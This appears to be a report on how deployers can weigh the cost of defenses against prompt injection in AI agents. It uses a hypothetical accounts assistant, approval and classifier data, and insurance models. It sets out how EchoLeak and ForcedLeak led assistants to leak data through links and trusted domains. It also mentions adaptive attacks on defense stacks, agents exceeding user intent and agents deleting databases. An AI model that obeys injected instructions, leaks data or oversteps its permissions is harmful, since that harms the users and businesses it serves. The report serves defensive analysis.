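*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public experiment in which anyone could email Fiu, an assistant built with the agent software OpenClaw, and try to make it reveal the contents of a file called "secrets.env". After the challenge reached the front page of the technology forum Hacker News, more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails. They impersonated administrators, invented security incidents and tried several languages, but Fiu never revealed the secret.

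Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a few lines of instructions never to reveal credentials, run commands, change its own files or send data out because of something in an email. Irarrázaval saw the model refer to these lines in its reasoning and concluded that simple instructions work with a powerful model.

The 6,000 emails were not independent attempts, since one person sent 20 variations in four minutes and many others had the same ideas. If they had been independent attempts by typical attackers, the success rate would be below about 0.05% per email, at 95% confidence. Counting people instead of emails gives an upper limit of about 0.15% per person.

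Neither figure applies to a professional fraudster, because the participants were mostly hobbyists who had seen a link and had little reason to spend weeks on the problem. They also couldn't learn which attempts had come close, because Irarrázaval had told Fiu not to reply, as answering every email would have been too expensive. He thinks an exchange of 20 emails would be more dangerous than 20 single attempts. A fraudster who wanted feedback could install the same software and practise in private. In Anthropic's tests with a graphical interface, the same model had also been much easier to attack.

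Fiu also had unusual reasons to be suspicious. At around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume of emails suggested a coordinated security exercise. Irarrázaval first gave it emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it warier of the rest, but he later had it process each email separately. By contrast, the wholesaler's assistant would see a single invoice containing an injection among hundreds of genuine ones.

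The main limitation for a deployer is that the experiment didn't measure utility. Fiu could do its job while refusing every request in the emails, but the accounts assistant has to act on invoices. A rule against acting on the contents of emails would stop most injections, but it would also prevent the assistant from making most payments.

The failed attacks still cost money. Processing the emails cost more than $500, or about 8 cents each, and Google suspended Fiu's email account for three days because the traffic looked fraudulent. If the wholesaler lost access to its accounts mailbox for three days, the late payments could cost it more than a small theft.

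### Approvals that people click through

In its manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks for the user's approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high acceptance rate is consistent with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would accept 97% of commands if 97% were safe. But many users seem to treat approval requests as an obstacle. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

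Anthropic had an outside company test how often people catch dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

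The experiment probably exaggerates human carelessness somewhat. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command did damage. A shell command is also harder to read than a payment to "Harlow Packaging, $412.50". Anthropic was about to replace manual approval as the default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. But the decline over a session comes from comparing testers in the same conditions, and it is what one would expect from people who see one safe request after another.

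Such a check prevents so little because bad payments are rare and the clerk misses most of them. Suppose one payment task in 1,000 contains an injection and, without approval, 30% of those injections would cause a bad payment. The clerk then sees one bad payment in about 3,300 approvals. At 20 seconds each and $30 an hour, these approvals take 18.5 hours and cost about $560. A clerk who catches 13.6% of bad payments stops about one in seven on average, so each one stopped costs about $4,100 of the clerk's time. At the 5% catch rate, it costs about $11,100. The earlier estimate of $670 assumed that the clerk would catch five out of six.

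A clerk who approves requests without reading them saves time but may catch nothing, and the assistant still has to wait for each approval. The company's records also show that a person approved every payment. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such approvals can create an illusion of oversight.

People review some requests more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality, not its safety, but they show that people read the plans. The wholesaler could therefore ask the clerk to confirm only payments to new or changed accounts. If these make up 10% of payments, the average cost of approval falls from 17 cents to less than 2 cents per task, and each request is unusual enough to deserve attention. This would not stop an injection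 that inflates a payment to an existing supplier, so the assistant would also need a check on amounts.

### Replacing approvals with a classifier or a sandbox

Auto mode, the automated check in the experiment, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. It lets harmless actions, such as reading files, proceed without review. For riskier actions, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material it retrieves. Injected text in a web page and a hijacked agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier directly.

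The classifier's fast first stage flags anything doubtful, including 8.5% of harmless actions in Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls. A slower second stage reconsiders the flagged actions, which reduces false blocks to 0.4% but also lets more bad actions through. The complete system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could be between about 9% and 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the system missed 5.7%.

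A false block rarely ends the task, because the agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way. A person takes over only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If false blocks were independent, a session with 100 reviewed actions would have a one-in-three chance of at least one. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, sees a refusal of some kind in about 10% of sessions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Teams that adopted auto mode produced about 25% more code changes for review. Users chose their own mode in both comparisons, so differences between users or their projects may explain part of both gaps. Even so, these figures are no evidence that replacing routine approvals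 with the classifier made sessions more dangerous.

The results carry over poorly to the accounts assistant because the classifier would not have enough information to detect a fraudulent payment. Its input would include the clerk's request to pay Harlow's bill and the account the assistant proposes to pay, but not whether the account number came from the supplier register or a poisoned invoice. Anthropic acknowledges this trade-off, and both posts still recommend careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

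A sandbox limits which files and networks an agent's tools can reach. This reduces L, although an injection can still succeed. Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that OpenClaw's sandbox is also optional. Developers who offer a sandbox but leave it off by default presumably expect many users to find the restrictions or upkeep too burdensome.

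A sandbox suits a coding agent, which can do much of its work inside one folder. But the accounts assistant has to reach the banking software, and a sandbox that allows this also lets it make a fraudulent payment.

### What companies and governments recommend giving up

OpenAI offers a much stricter configuration of ChatGPT called Lockdown Mode. The company introduced it for organisations in February (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026) and began extending it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, it limits browsing to stored copies of pages and switches off agent mode, deep research (which compiles reports from many sources) and file downloads for data analysis. On personal accounts it also blocks live access to outside services and many actions in connected apps.

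All of these features could carry private data to an attacker. Lockdown Mode closes these routes with fixed rules that an injection can't override. ChatGPT can still read an injection, and a poisoned file can still make an answer wrong. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI security, considers sending the data out the easiest part of such an attack to block without making the system far less useful.

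OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode, which it intends for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. In terms of the break-even test, OpenAI judges that L/V exceeds the break-even ratio for these people but not for most others. It has published no estimate of q, a or L to support this. Willison takes the mode to imply that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data.

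Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, which reduces the utility they lose. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI instead puts an "Elevated Risk" label on the setting that gives Codex internet access and lets the developer decide whether to turn it on. Lockdown Mode on a personal or small-business account would effectively leave the wholesaler without an accounts assistant, because the assistant couldn't act in other software to prepare payments.

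Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule and not a product setting. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. This rule resembles the one the Frontier Model Forum describes, but this rule's third property also covers actions such as payments, which can do harm without sending data out.

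The accounts assistant has all three properties, and the wholesaler could remove any one. It could accept email only from registered suppliers, although this fails if a criminal takes over a supplier's mailbox. It could cut off access to the supplier records and banking software, but then the assistant could do little. Or it could require approval for each payment. Meta suggests approval for its hypothetical travel agent too, but warns that a user may confirm without checking. If clerks were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, most fraudulent payments would still go through, even with an assistant that complied with the rule.

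Meta allows an agent to change its permissions during a session, as long as no attack can pass through all three stages. It concedes that some uses people want will be hard to fit within the rule, such as background work where human approval would be disruptive. The rule doesn't consider how much a task is worth or how much harm an attack could do, so the same limits apply to an agent that can spend $20 and one that can spend $2 million.

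David C argues that deployers should assume a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the agent has, and should rely mainly on fixed limits outside the model to contain the damage. He endorses a simple rule from a discussion between developers, that a model processing information from some party should have only that party's privileges. According to The Record, the rule's proposer acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

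A supplier is allowed to submit an invoice and ask when payment will arrive, but not to release money. Under this rule, the assistant could file invoices and draft answers while reading supplier emails, but could not pay anything. A separate process that never reads the emails could then pay the invoices that match a purchase order and an account already on file. The wholesaler would keep automatic payment only for routine bills.

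### Why a default setting is weak evidence of safety

A company that sells agents doesn't face the same risks as its customers. If it turns on a strict defense for everyone, some customers will notice the failed tasks and move to a competitor. Much of the damage from attacks that succeed without that defense falls on the customers.

Suppose the wholesaler should isolate its assistant if a successful attack costs more than $2,000. A seller that would lose sales equal to the full value of the failed tasks, but expected to bear only a tenth of the fraud losses, would make isolation the default only if an attack cost more than $20,000. But one widely reported theft could also cost the seller far more in lost business than it cost the victim, and the seller might then restrict a feature that most customers could use safely.

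Companies use these announcements to compete. Anthropic's post on auto mode advertises the extra output, announces an end to the classifier charge on several plans, and includes a comparison in which OpenAI's coding agent did worse. A company is more likely to publish results that favor its product, though that doesn't make the measurements wrong.

Warnings and optional settings also affect who is responsible when something goes wrong. OpenAI presents its risk labels as a way for users to make informed choices, and some users need different settings from others. The labels could also help the company argue in a dispute that a customer had accepted the risk. A government body such as the National Cyber Security Centre has no product to sell, but it also loses nothing when a business follows its advice and completes fewer tasks.

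A deployer should therefore give more weight to a company's decision to switch a feature off than to its decision to leave one on. OpenAI disabled some of ChatGPT's most heavily promoted abilities in Lockdown Mode, which is good evidence that it could not secure them to the standard that mode's users need. Leaving them on by default for everyone else shows only that OpenAI expects most customers to prefer them on. The wholesaler, whose assistant can move money, has more to lose than most of those customers.

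## Loss records, surveys and insurance models as estimates of damage

The loss per successful attack, L, depends on what the deployed agent can access, so a seller's default settings are a poor guide to it. A deployer can estimate L by listing what a hijacked agent could do with its current permissions and assigning a monetary cost to each outcome.

### Pricing what a hijacked agent can do

Someone who hijacks the accounts assistant could redirect money, copy data from the mailbox or alter supplier records. Each outcome would also take work to investigate and repair, and some could lead to claims from suppliers. The table lists four outcomes with invented costs.

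| Result of the attack | Share of successful attacks | Cost to the wholesaler | Contribution to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary contains a misleading sentence, which the clerk corrects | 70% | $20 | $14 |
| The assistant pays one invoice to the wrong account | 25% | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| The attacker copies prices and bank details from the mailbox | 4% | $30,000 | $1,200 |
| The attacker alters supplier records and receives a week's payments | 1% | $400,000 | $4,000 |

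The last column adds up to an L of $6,214. Each price should combine several items. The $4,000 for a misdirected invoice might be a $3,500 payment, minus $500 the bank recovers, plus $1,000 of staff time and outside help. Most of the $30,000 for copied data would go to lawyers, notices to suppliers and a search of the logs.

The shares must be calculated from successful attacks, not attempted ones, and the prices should exclude the value of the spoiled task, which U already covers. If an insurer would repay part of the loss, L falls, but the premium adds to the running cost c.

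FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a widely used method for this kind of estimate. It splits risk into how often losses occur and how large they are. The frequency is the number of threat events in a year times the chance that each causes a loss. For an agent, this is the number of tasks times q times a. The size includes primary losses, which the company suffers directly, and secondary losses, which come from the reactions of customers, regulators or courts. FAIR sorts both into six forms: lost productivity, response, replacement of assets, fines and judgments, lost competitive advantage, and damage to reputation. Checked against this list, the table lacks an entry for suppliers who stop trusting the wholesaler's emails.

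If the assistant handles 20,000 payments a year, one in 1,000 contains an injection and 30% of injections succeed, the wholesaler can expect six successful attacks a year, costing about $37,300. Isolation that lowers the success rate to 5% reduces this to one attack a year, costing about $6,200. FAIR analysts normally enter a range for each quantity instead of a single number and simulate thousands of possible years. This lets them estimate the chance of losing more than, say, $100,000 in a year, though the simulation only shows the uncertainty and does not reduce it.

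A deployer that estimates the frequency and size of losses separately can also use different records for each. Few records of injections exist, but invoice fraud is an old crime, and a stolen payment costs the same whether a forged letter or an injection redirected it. The wholesaler can estimate the size of that loss from past fraud cases, but it can't use them to estimate how often injections will succeed.

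### What case reports record

The best-known injection flaws in commercial products have no recorded losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit without the victim clicking on anything. The attacker would send an email containing instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents, and the instructions would make it write an image link with confidential text in the web address. The user's software would fetch the image automatically, sending the text to the attacker. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and published it in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. Microsoft said no customers were affected.

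In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a similar flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce. An attacker could type instructions into a public form for sales enquiries and wait for an employee to ask the agent about the enquiry. The agent would then send customer records to a web domain that Salesforce still trusted even though its registration had lapsed. Noma's researchers bought the domain for $5 and demonstrated the attack, but they did not report any theft. Salesforce has since restricted the addresses its agents can send data to.

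Both flaws scored above 9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, which rates how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much access it gives, but not the resulting losses. No losses were recorded, but some may have occurred, because a theft through an image link leaves few traces and a victim may never notice it. These cases are most useful to a deployer as entries for the list of outcomes. EchoLeak shows that an assistant might leak data through a link in its answer, a risk the wholesaler may have missed by assuming that leaks require outgoing email.

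A story about an injection that caused a $250,000 transfer also circulates, but it is undocumented. A deployer whose agent could send that much can use the sum as a hypothetical outcome, but not as evidence that such losses occur.

Some documented losses involve agents but no attacker. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites cases from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents mistakenly deleted production databases and users' home directories. These cases can help estimate the cost of the "systems altered" outcome, because restoring a database costs about the same whether the agent deleted it by accident or on an attacker's instructions.

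The largest theft involving an AI tool occurred at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to download a coding test that contained malware. On October 20, the attackers used this engineer's infected machine and one of Binance's own AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they ran a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets.

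EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) adds that the attackers found a token on one developer's device that gave them access to deploy software. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal argues that only the use of the victim's own AI tool was new, and that none of the other steps required a model.

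None of these accounts mentions prompt injection or explains what the AI tool did. The attackers already controlled an employee's computer, so they may have given the tool commands as that employee. If so, isolating the tool from untrusted documents would not have stopped them, but narrower permissions might have. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and plans an independent review, which may establish whether the attackers used prompt injection. Until then, a deployer should not count the theft as a loss from injection.

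The size of the loss is uncertain too. The $6.34 billion is a preliminary estimate, and by early November about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or blocked. If Binance recovered all of that, its net loss would be about $3.5 billion. Adding the full $6.34 billion to a list of 1,000 incidents averaging $1 million each would raise the average to $7.3 million, so the average would depend mostly on whether this one case was included.

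### IBM's average of $5.89 million

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average cost of a prompt injection breach at $5.89 million, a widely quoted figure that comes from IBM's annual survey of breached organisations. The average was $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's training data from its answers, and $4.99 million for all breaches.

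The survey covered 602 organisations, and SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes interviews across 16 countries and 17 industries. IBM doesn't give the number of injection cases. According to the legal blog Alston Privacy, 21% of the organisations had incidents involving AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier. That is about 126 organisations, only some of which suffered an injection. If there were 30 injection cases and one cost $60 million, the other 29 would average about $4 million. The $900,000 gap between injection and the overall average could therefore come from one company's unusually large loss, or from AI applications being more common in large companies, where any breach costs more.

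A larger problem for a deployer is that IBM surveyed only organisations that had suffered a data breach. A hijacked assistant that adds a false sentence to a summary, or sends one payment to the wrong account, causes no data breach, so it would not appear in the survey. If one successful injection in 1,000 led to a breach costing $5.89 million and the rest cost $100 each, the average loss per successful injection would be about $6,000, roughly a thousandth of IBM's figure.

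An L of $5.89 million would be far too high for the wholesaler, because an assistant that can reach one account holding $50,000 is very unlikely to cause a loss that large. With that value in the running example, isolation would pay for itself even if only one task in 2.9 million contained an injection. If one in 1,000 did, the isolated assistant would complete $4 of work per task and incur about $295 of expected losses, so the wholesaler would have to abandon it.

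The AI-related breaches in IBM's survey also had mixed causes. Many involved compromised connections to other software, vulnerable applications or badly configured cloud services, and 92% of the organisations affected lacked proper access controls on their AI systems. An injection may have been only one step in a breach that other weaknesses made expensive. IBM sells products that address these weaknesses, which is a reason to want the underlying counts but not to dismiss the survey.

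IBM (2026) also reported in its press release that an "AI-enabled" breach cost $6 million on average, a figure that is easy to confuse with the previous one. In these breaches, criminals used AI in the attack, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware, and the victim may not have had an AI agent.

The survey is more useful for checking whether a list of costs is complete. Detection, escalation and lost business together made up 63% of breach costs, so a deployer that counts only the legal fees from a data leak has probably left out most of the loss.

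### Pricing an agent one task at a time

Xu, Dai and colleagues propose a method called trace-economic underwriting, which prices the risk of each task instead of each breach. A trace is the log of an agent's tool calls during one task. Fixed rules classify each call, for example as a read, a database change or a payment, and score how hard it would be to reverse, how much it affects and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused any damage. The method combines these scores with the customer's assets to estimate the expected insurance claim:

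expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a claim, and v is a discount for weak evidence that the agent caused the loss. S is the size of the loss, D the deductible, C the most the insurer will pay, and ρ the share of the remaining loss that the customer bears. E is the average over possible values of S.

Suppose a batch of payments has a 1% chance of causing a $400,000 loss. The policy has a $10,000 deductible, a $250,000 limit and a 10% customer share, and v is 0.8. The loss above the deductible is $390,000, but the limit caps it at $250,000. Subtracting the customer's share leaves $225,000, and multiplying by v to discount for evidence leaves $180,000. At a 1% chance, the expected claim is $1,800. The total expected loss is $4,000, so the wholesaler still bears $2,200. It should use the full $4,000 when it chooses defenses, unless its premium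 would fall to reflect the claims it prevents.

Xu, Dai and colleagues also give a rule for when to interrupt the agent. Someone should review an action, test it in a sandbox or stop it if

expected loss avoided ≥ added cost of intervening

In one of the paper's examples, an agent repairs some code and then changes a production database. The estimated chance of failure stays at 4.7% while the agent reads files, then rises to 5.9% when it edits the code and 22.6% when it changes the database. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss for the completed task is $6,453. The paper assumes that a review at a coding company costs $80, so checking the database change would be worthwhile if it avoided even 2% of the expected loss.

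The paper applies its rule to 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of logs of coding agents repairing software. The table compares the rule with other policies. The baseline is calculated from the 72% reduction the paper reports for the rule.

| Policy | Share of tasks interrupted | Average modelled loss in the worst 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Intervene on every deletion, database change or financial action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
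| Follow the advice of a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| Intervene when the avoided loss exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The rule achieves about the same reduction as the panel with just over a third as many interruptions. It interrupts less often because it allows dangerous-looking actions when little is at stake, which a list of forbidden tools can't do. A deployer could do the same with approvals by asking the clerk to check a $40,000 payment but not a $40 one.

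Xu, Dai and colleagues assigned real traces to imaginary customers, such as a coding company with an average of $35,000 in assets at risk and a financial firm with $250,000. The losses are therefore hypothetical, though they used 31 public cases to help set their size. They describe the results as evidence about which policy is better, not as insurance rates. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but the labels were already filled in, which makes agreement more likely. The audit didn't test whether the dollar amounts were right.

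The 72% figure also depends on the model's assumption that a review avoids a fixed share of the expected loss, set separately for each type of customer. Real reviewers may catch far less. If an action has an expected loss of $500 and a review costs $80, a reviewer who prevents 90% of the loss saves $450. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of dangerous actions, as the paid testers of Claude Code did, saves $68, which is less than the review costs.

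The method also fits accidents better than injections. It gives every read action a risk of zero, on the grounds that reading can't change anything outside the agent. But an injection reaches an agent through what the agent reads, and in EchoLeak, fetching an image was enough to send data out. A deployer using this scoring would need to treat any request to an outside address as a possible disclosure.

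### Why insurers have no better figure

Insurers could in principle estimate L from their claims records, as they do for fires and car accidents, but those records barely exist for agents. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) notes that public loss data remains limited. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose contributors include insurers and AI researchers, describes the risk as largely unpriced. Most of it falls under existing cyber and liability policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, known as silent coverage.

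Zhu and Trout and colleagues disagree about how soon this will change. Zhu points out that cyber insurance matured through scenarios and stress tests before insurers had long claims histories, and expects agent insurance to do the same. Trout and colleagues think past claims will be less useful for agents, because the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months, so a record of last year's losses describes a different technology. They propose using performance test results instead. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk and so has a commercial interest in the proposed market, though the report's argument for testing doesn't depend on that.

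Until insurers have claims data, a premium isn't independent evidence of L, because an insurer that sets prices using attack tests and invented scenarios has the same information as the deployer. The questions on an insurer's application form may be more useful than the price. Zhu argues that insurers should ask which actions a company has delegated to its agent, which approvals those actions need and which systems the agent can change. The wholesaler needs the same answers for its own list of outcomes.

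A deployer also can't assume that an existing policy would pay. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that coverage under a cyber policy may depend on whether an injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". A lawyer could argue either way, because the assistant had permission to open the mailbox and make payments, and the attacker only sent it an email. Some newer exclusions clearly rule out coverage, such as one for general liability policies that applies to any loss "arising out of generative artificial intelligence".

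Leung and colleagues relied mostly on public descriptions of policies rather than the contracts, so their map probably overstates how much insurers would pay. The wholesaler should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers a payment its assistant made because of an injected instruction. The wholesaler should subtract nothing from L unless the insurer says yes.

For agents that combine private data, untrusted content and outside communication, Leung and colleagues recommend putting controls in place before coverage. They see the market's reliance on a few AI models as the new problem for insurers. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. An injection that works on one customer's agent may therefore work on thousands of others on the same day.

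This undermines the usual basis of insurance. If losses are independent, an insurer with many customers can predict its total payments closely. Xu, Dai and colleagues show what happens when a shared failure occurs with probability s. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

s × (1 − s) × (average loss in a shared failure − average loss otherwise)²

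and never falls below it. Suppose customers lose $6,000 each in a normal year, but there is a 1% chance that one injection succeeds everywhere and costs each of them $400,000. The average loss is $9,940 a year, and the standard deviation stays above $39,000 however many customers the insurer has. With 1,000 customers, an insurer that charged the average would collect about $10 million a year and owe $400 million in the bad one. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now, which leaves deployers to bear the losses that are most likely to strike many companies at once.

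### Averages and the worst 5% of outcomes

In the table of outcomes for the accounts assistant, the typical successful attack costs $20, but the average is $6,214. The rarest outcome, a $400,000 loss in 1% of successes, contributes 64% of that average. A company relying on its own records would usually get the average wrong. If it had records of 50 past successful attacks, there is a 61% chance that none of them would include the $400,000 loss. The recorded average would then be around $2,200, about a third of the true figure. If exactly one did, the recorded average would be around $10,200. A list of possible outcomes with rough probabilities can therefore be a better basis for L than a short record of real losses.

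Even a correct average loss can be the wrong basis for a decision if the company couldn't survive the worst outcome. The usual measure of this danger is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, also called conditional value at risk. The worst 5% of successful attacks on the assistant consist of the two most expensive outcomes and cost $104,000 on average.

The average loss in the worst 5% of cases depends heavily on what counts as a case. If a case is a single task, far fewer than 5% of cases involve any loss, so the worst 5% contain every loss and many harmless tasks. Their average is then always exactly 20 times the average over all tasks, so it adds no information. A deployer should use whole years as cases instead.

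Suppose one payment task in 5,000 contains an injection, so the wholesaler's 20,000 tasks a year include four injections. On average, 1.2 attacks a year succeed against the open assistant and 0.2 against the isolated one. Isolation saves about $6,200 a year in expected losses but costs $10,000 in lost tasks, so the wholesaler is about $3,800 a year worse off on average. But isolation cuts the average loss in the worst 5% of years from about $120,000 to about $24,000.

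Insurers add a charge for such years. In the formula Xu, Dai and colleagues use, the premium includes the expected loss plus λ times the average of the worst 5%, where λ reflects the cost of holding money in reserve. With a λ of 0.3, the premium for the database task described earlier is $12,324, nearly twice the expected loss. A deployer can make the same adjustment. Isolation lowers the wholesaler's worst-5% average by $96,000, so it is worth the extra $3,800 if λ is above about 0.04, meaning the wholesaler would pay at least four cents a year to lower that average by a dollar.

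Whether the wholesaler should pay for isolation depends on its finances. A company with millions in reserve can absorb a $400,000 loss and should mostly go by the average loss. If the same loss would bankrupt the wholesaler, its owners would lose the value of the business as well as the stolen money. Isolation lowers the yearly chance of that loss from 1.2% to 0.2%, so it pays for itself if bankruptcy would destroy at least $380,000 in business value on top of the $400,000 stolen.

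The 5% cutoff is only a convention, and it can hide an even rarer loss. The isolated assistant's worst years average $24,000, which the wholesaler could probably afford, but about one year in 500 would still include the $400,000 loss. A company should also find the smallest loss it could not survive and estimate the chance of that loss directly.

A large company whose hundreds of agents all run on the same model faces the insurer's problem on a smaller scale. One injection can hijack many of the agents in the same week, so good and bad results may not cancel out. Limits on what each agent can do reduce such losses even when the injection works on every agent. If the wholesaler capped payments to recently changed accounts so that the altered-records attack could cost at most $20,000, L would fall from $6,214 to about $2,400, and the worst 5% of successful attacks would average $28,000 instead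 of $104,000.

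## Where a further layer of defense stops paying

An agent that already has some protection still faces an expected loss of q × a × L per task. Another layer of defense can remove no more than that, so the most task utility it can be worth giving up is

q × a × L / V

The wholesaler's list of outcomes gave an L of $6,214. If one task in 1,000 contains an injection and 5% of injections succeed, the remaining expected loss is 31 cents per task, or about 6 points of utility on tasks worth $5. A further layer that lowers utility by 7 points can't pay for itself, even if it stops every attack. If only 0.4% of injections succeed, the most utility a further layer can give up and still break even is about half a point.

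### Stacking 13 defenses

*DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of stacking defenses. It tested 13 defenses that leave the model itself unchanged, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on AgentDojo. The 66 configurations were no defense, each defense alone, and 52 combinations of two, three or four defenses. Each configuration was run 40 times without attacks and 240 times with them, 40 for each of six injection styles.

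Besides the attack success rate, they reported TDR, a broader measure that also counts every attacked run in which the agent uses a tool that can change something, such as one that sends messages or makes payments. The table also includes CaMeL and Melon, two designs that Chen, Li and colleagues tested for comparison.

| Configuration | Benign utility | Attack success | TDR | Tokens, relative to no defense |
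|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 80.0% | 13.3% | 53.9% | 1.00 |
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 47.9% | 0.60 |
| TaskShield and CommandSans | 50.0% | 0.0% | 27.4% | 3.03 |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.14 |
| Melon | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.32 |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.86 |

The best pair combines Delimiters, which puts markers around everything a tool returns to show that it came from outside, with ToolFilter, which limits the tools the agent can use. Its break-even loss ratio against no defense is 0.025 / (q × 0.129), or about 0.2/q. With one injection in 1,000 tasks and a task value of $5, the pair is worth using if a successful attack costs more than about $970. When Chen, Li and colleagues doubled the sample, the pair's utility loss grew from 2.5 to 8.8 points, which raises the threshold to about $3,500.

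Moving from the pair to the four-defense stack lowers utility by another 72.5 points and attack success by 0.4 points. The ratio is 0.725 / (q × 0.004), or about 181/q, so the stack is worthwhile only if an attack costs more than about $906,000. The 0.4% comes from a single success in 240 runs, and the true rate could be as high as 2.3%. At that rate, the threshold would still be about $158,000.

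A company with that much at stake would do about as well with no assistant. The pair's expected value falls to zero at a ratio of 194/q, or $969,000. Above that, the four-defense stack is better than the pair but completes only 25 cents' worth of work per task before running costs.

These figures come from fixed attacks. Chen, Li and colleagues also wrote attacks for three of the stacks, using knowledge of each stack's defenses and their order. These attacks succeeded in 8 of 100 runs against the pair and 8 of 100 against the four-defense stack. The attacks differed between the two stacks, so the comparison is only approximate, but it gives no sign that the two extra defenses added any protection against an attacker who had studied them.

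### How layers interfere with each other

Chen, Li and colleagues traced the causes of the four-defense stack's 38 failures on ordinary tasks. Interference between defenses caused 30 of them. Six matched a failure that one of the defenses caused by itself, and the other two were unclear.

In one task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" into a file. CommandSans removes text that looks like a command but skips anything shorter than eight characters, so it would normally leave this title alone. Spotlighting had added markers that made the title long enough to check, so CommandSans deleted "Help" as an instruction and the agent wrote " me". In another task, Spotlighting attached a marker to the file number "3", and the agent looked for a file that didn't exist. An invoice number could fail to match a purchase order for the same reason.

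This kind of interference helps explain why some types of pair lose more utility than others. Thirteen pairs combined a defense that edits text with one that restricts tools or checks actions. On average, their task completion rate was 16.0 points lower than that of the better defense in the pair alone. For thirteen pairs that only edit or filter text, the average drop was 19.8 points. Two defenses that edit the same text can damage each other's output, whereas a tool restriction doesn't change the text.

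But the gap in utility depends heavily on two text-only pairs that lost more than 50 points each. The other 11 lost only 13.0 points on average. The gap in security is a better reason to include a control on actions, because 7.1% of attacks succeeded against the text-only pairs and 1.7% against the pairs with an action control. Part of that gap comes from the strength of the two action controls in the study, TaskShield and ToolFilter.

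Better engineering can recover some of the lost tasks. When Chen, Li and colleagues changed the four-defense stack so that cleaned text kept a record of its source, benign utility rose from 5% to 35%, and still no attack succeeded. The break-even ratio against the pair fell from 181/q to 106/q. They also condensed their repairs into 11 rules, which a coding agent used to repair six pairs it had no repair examples for. The repaired pairs completed all of their ordinary tasks, up from 67%, although each pair had only eight such tasks.

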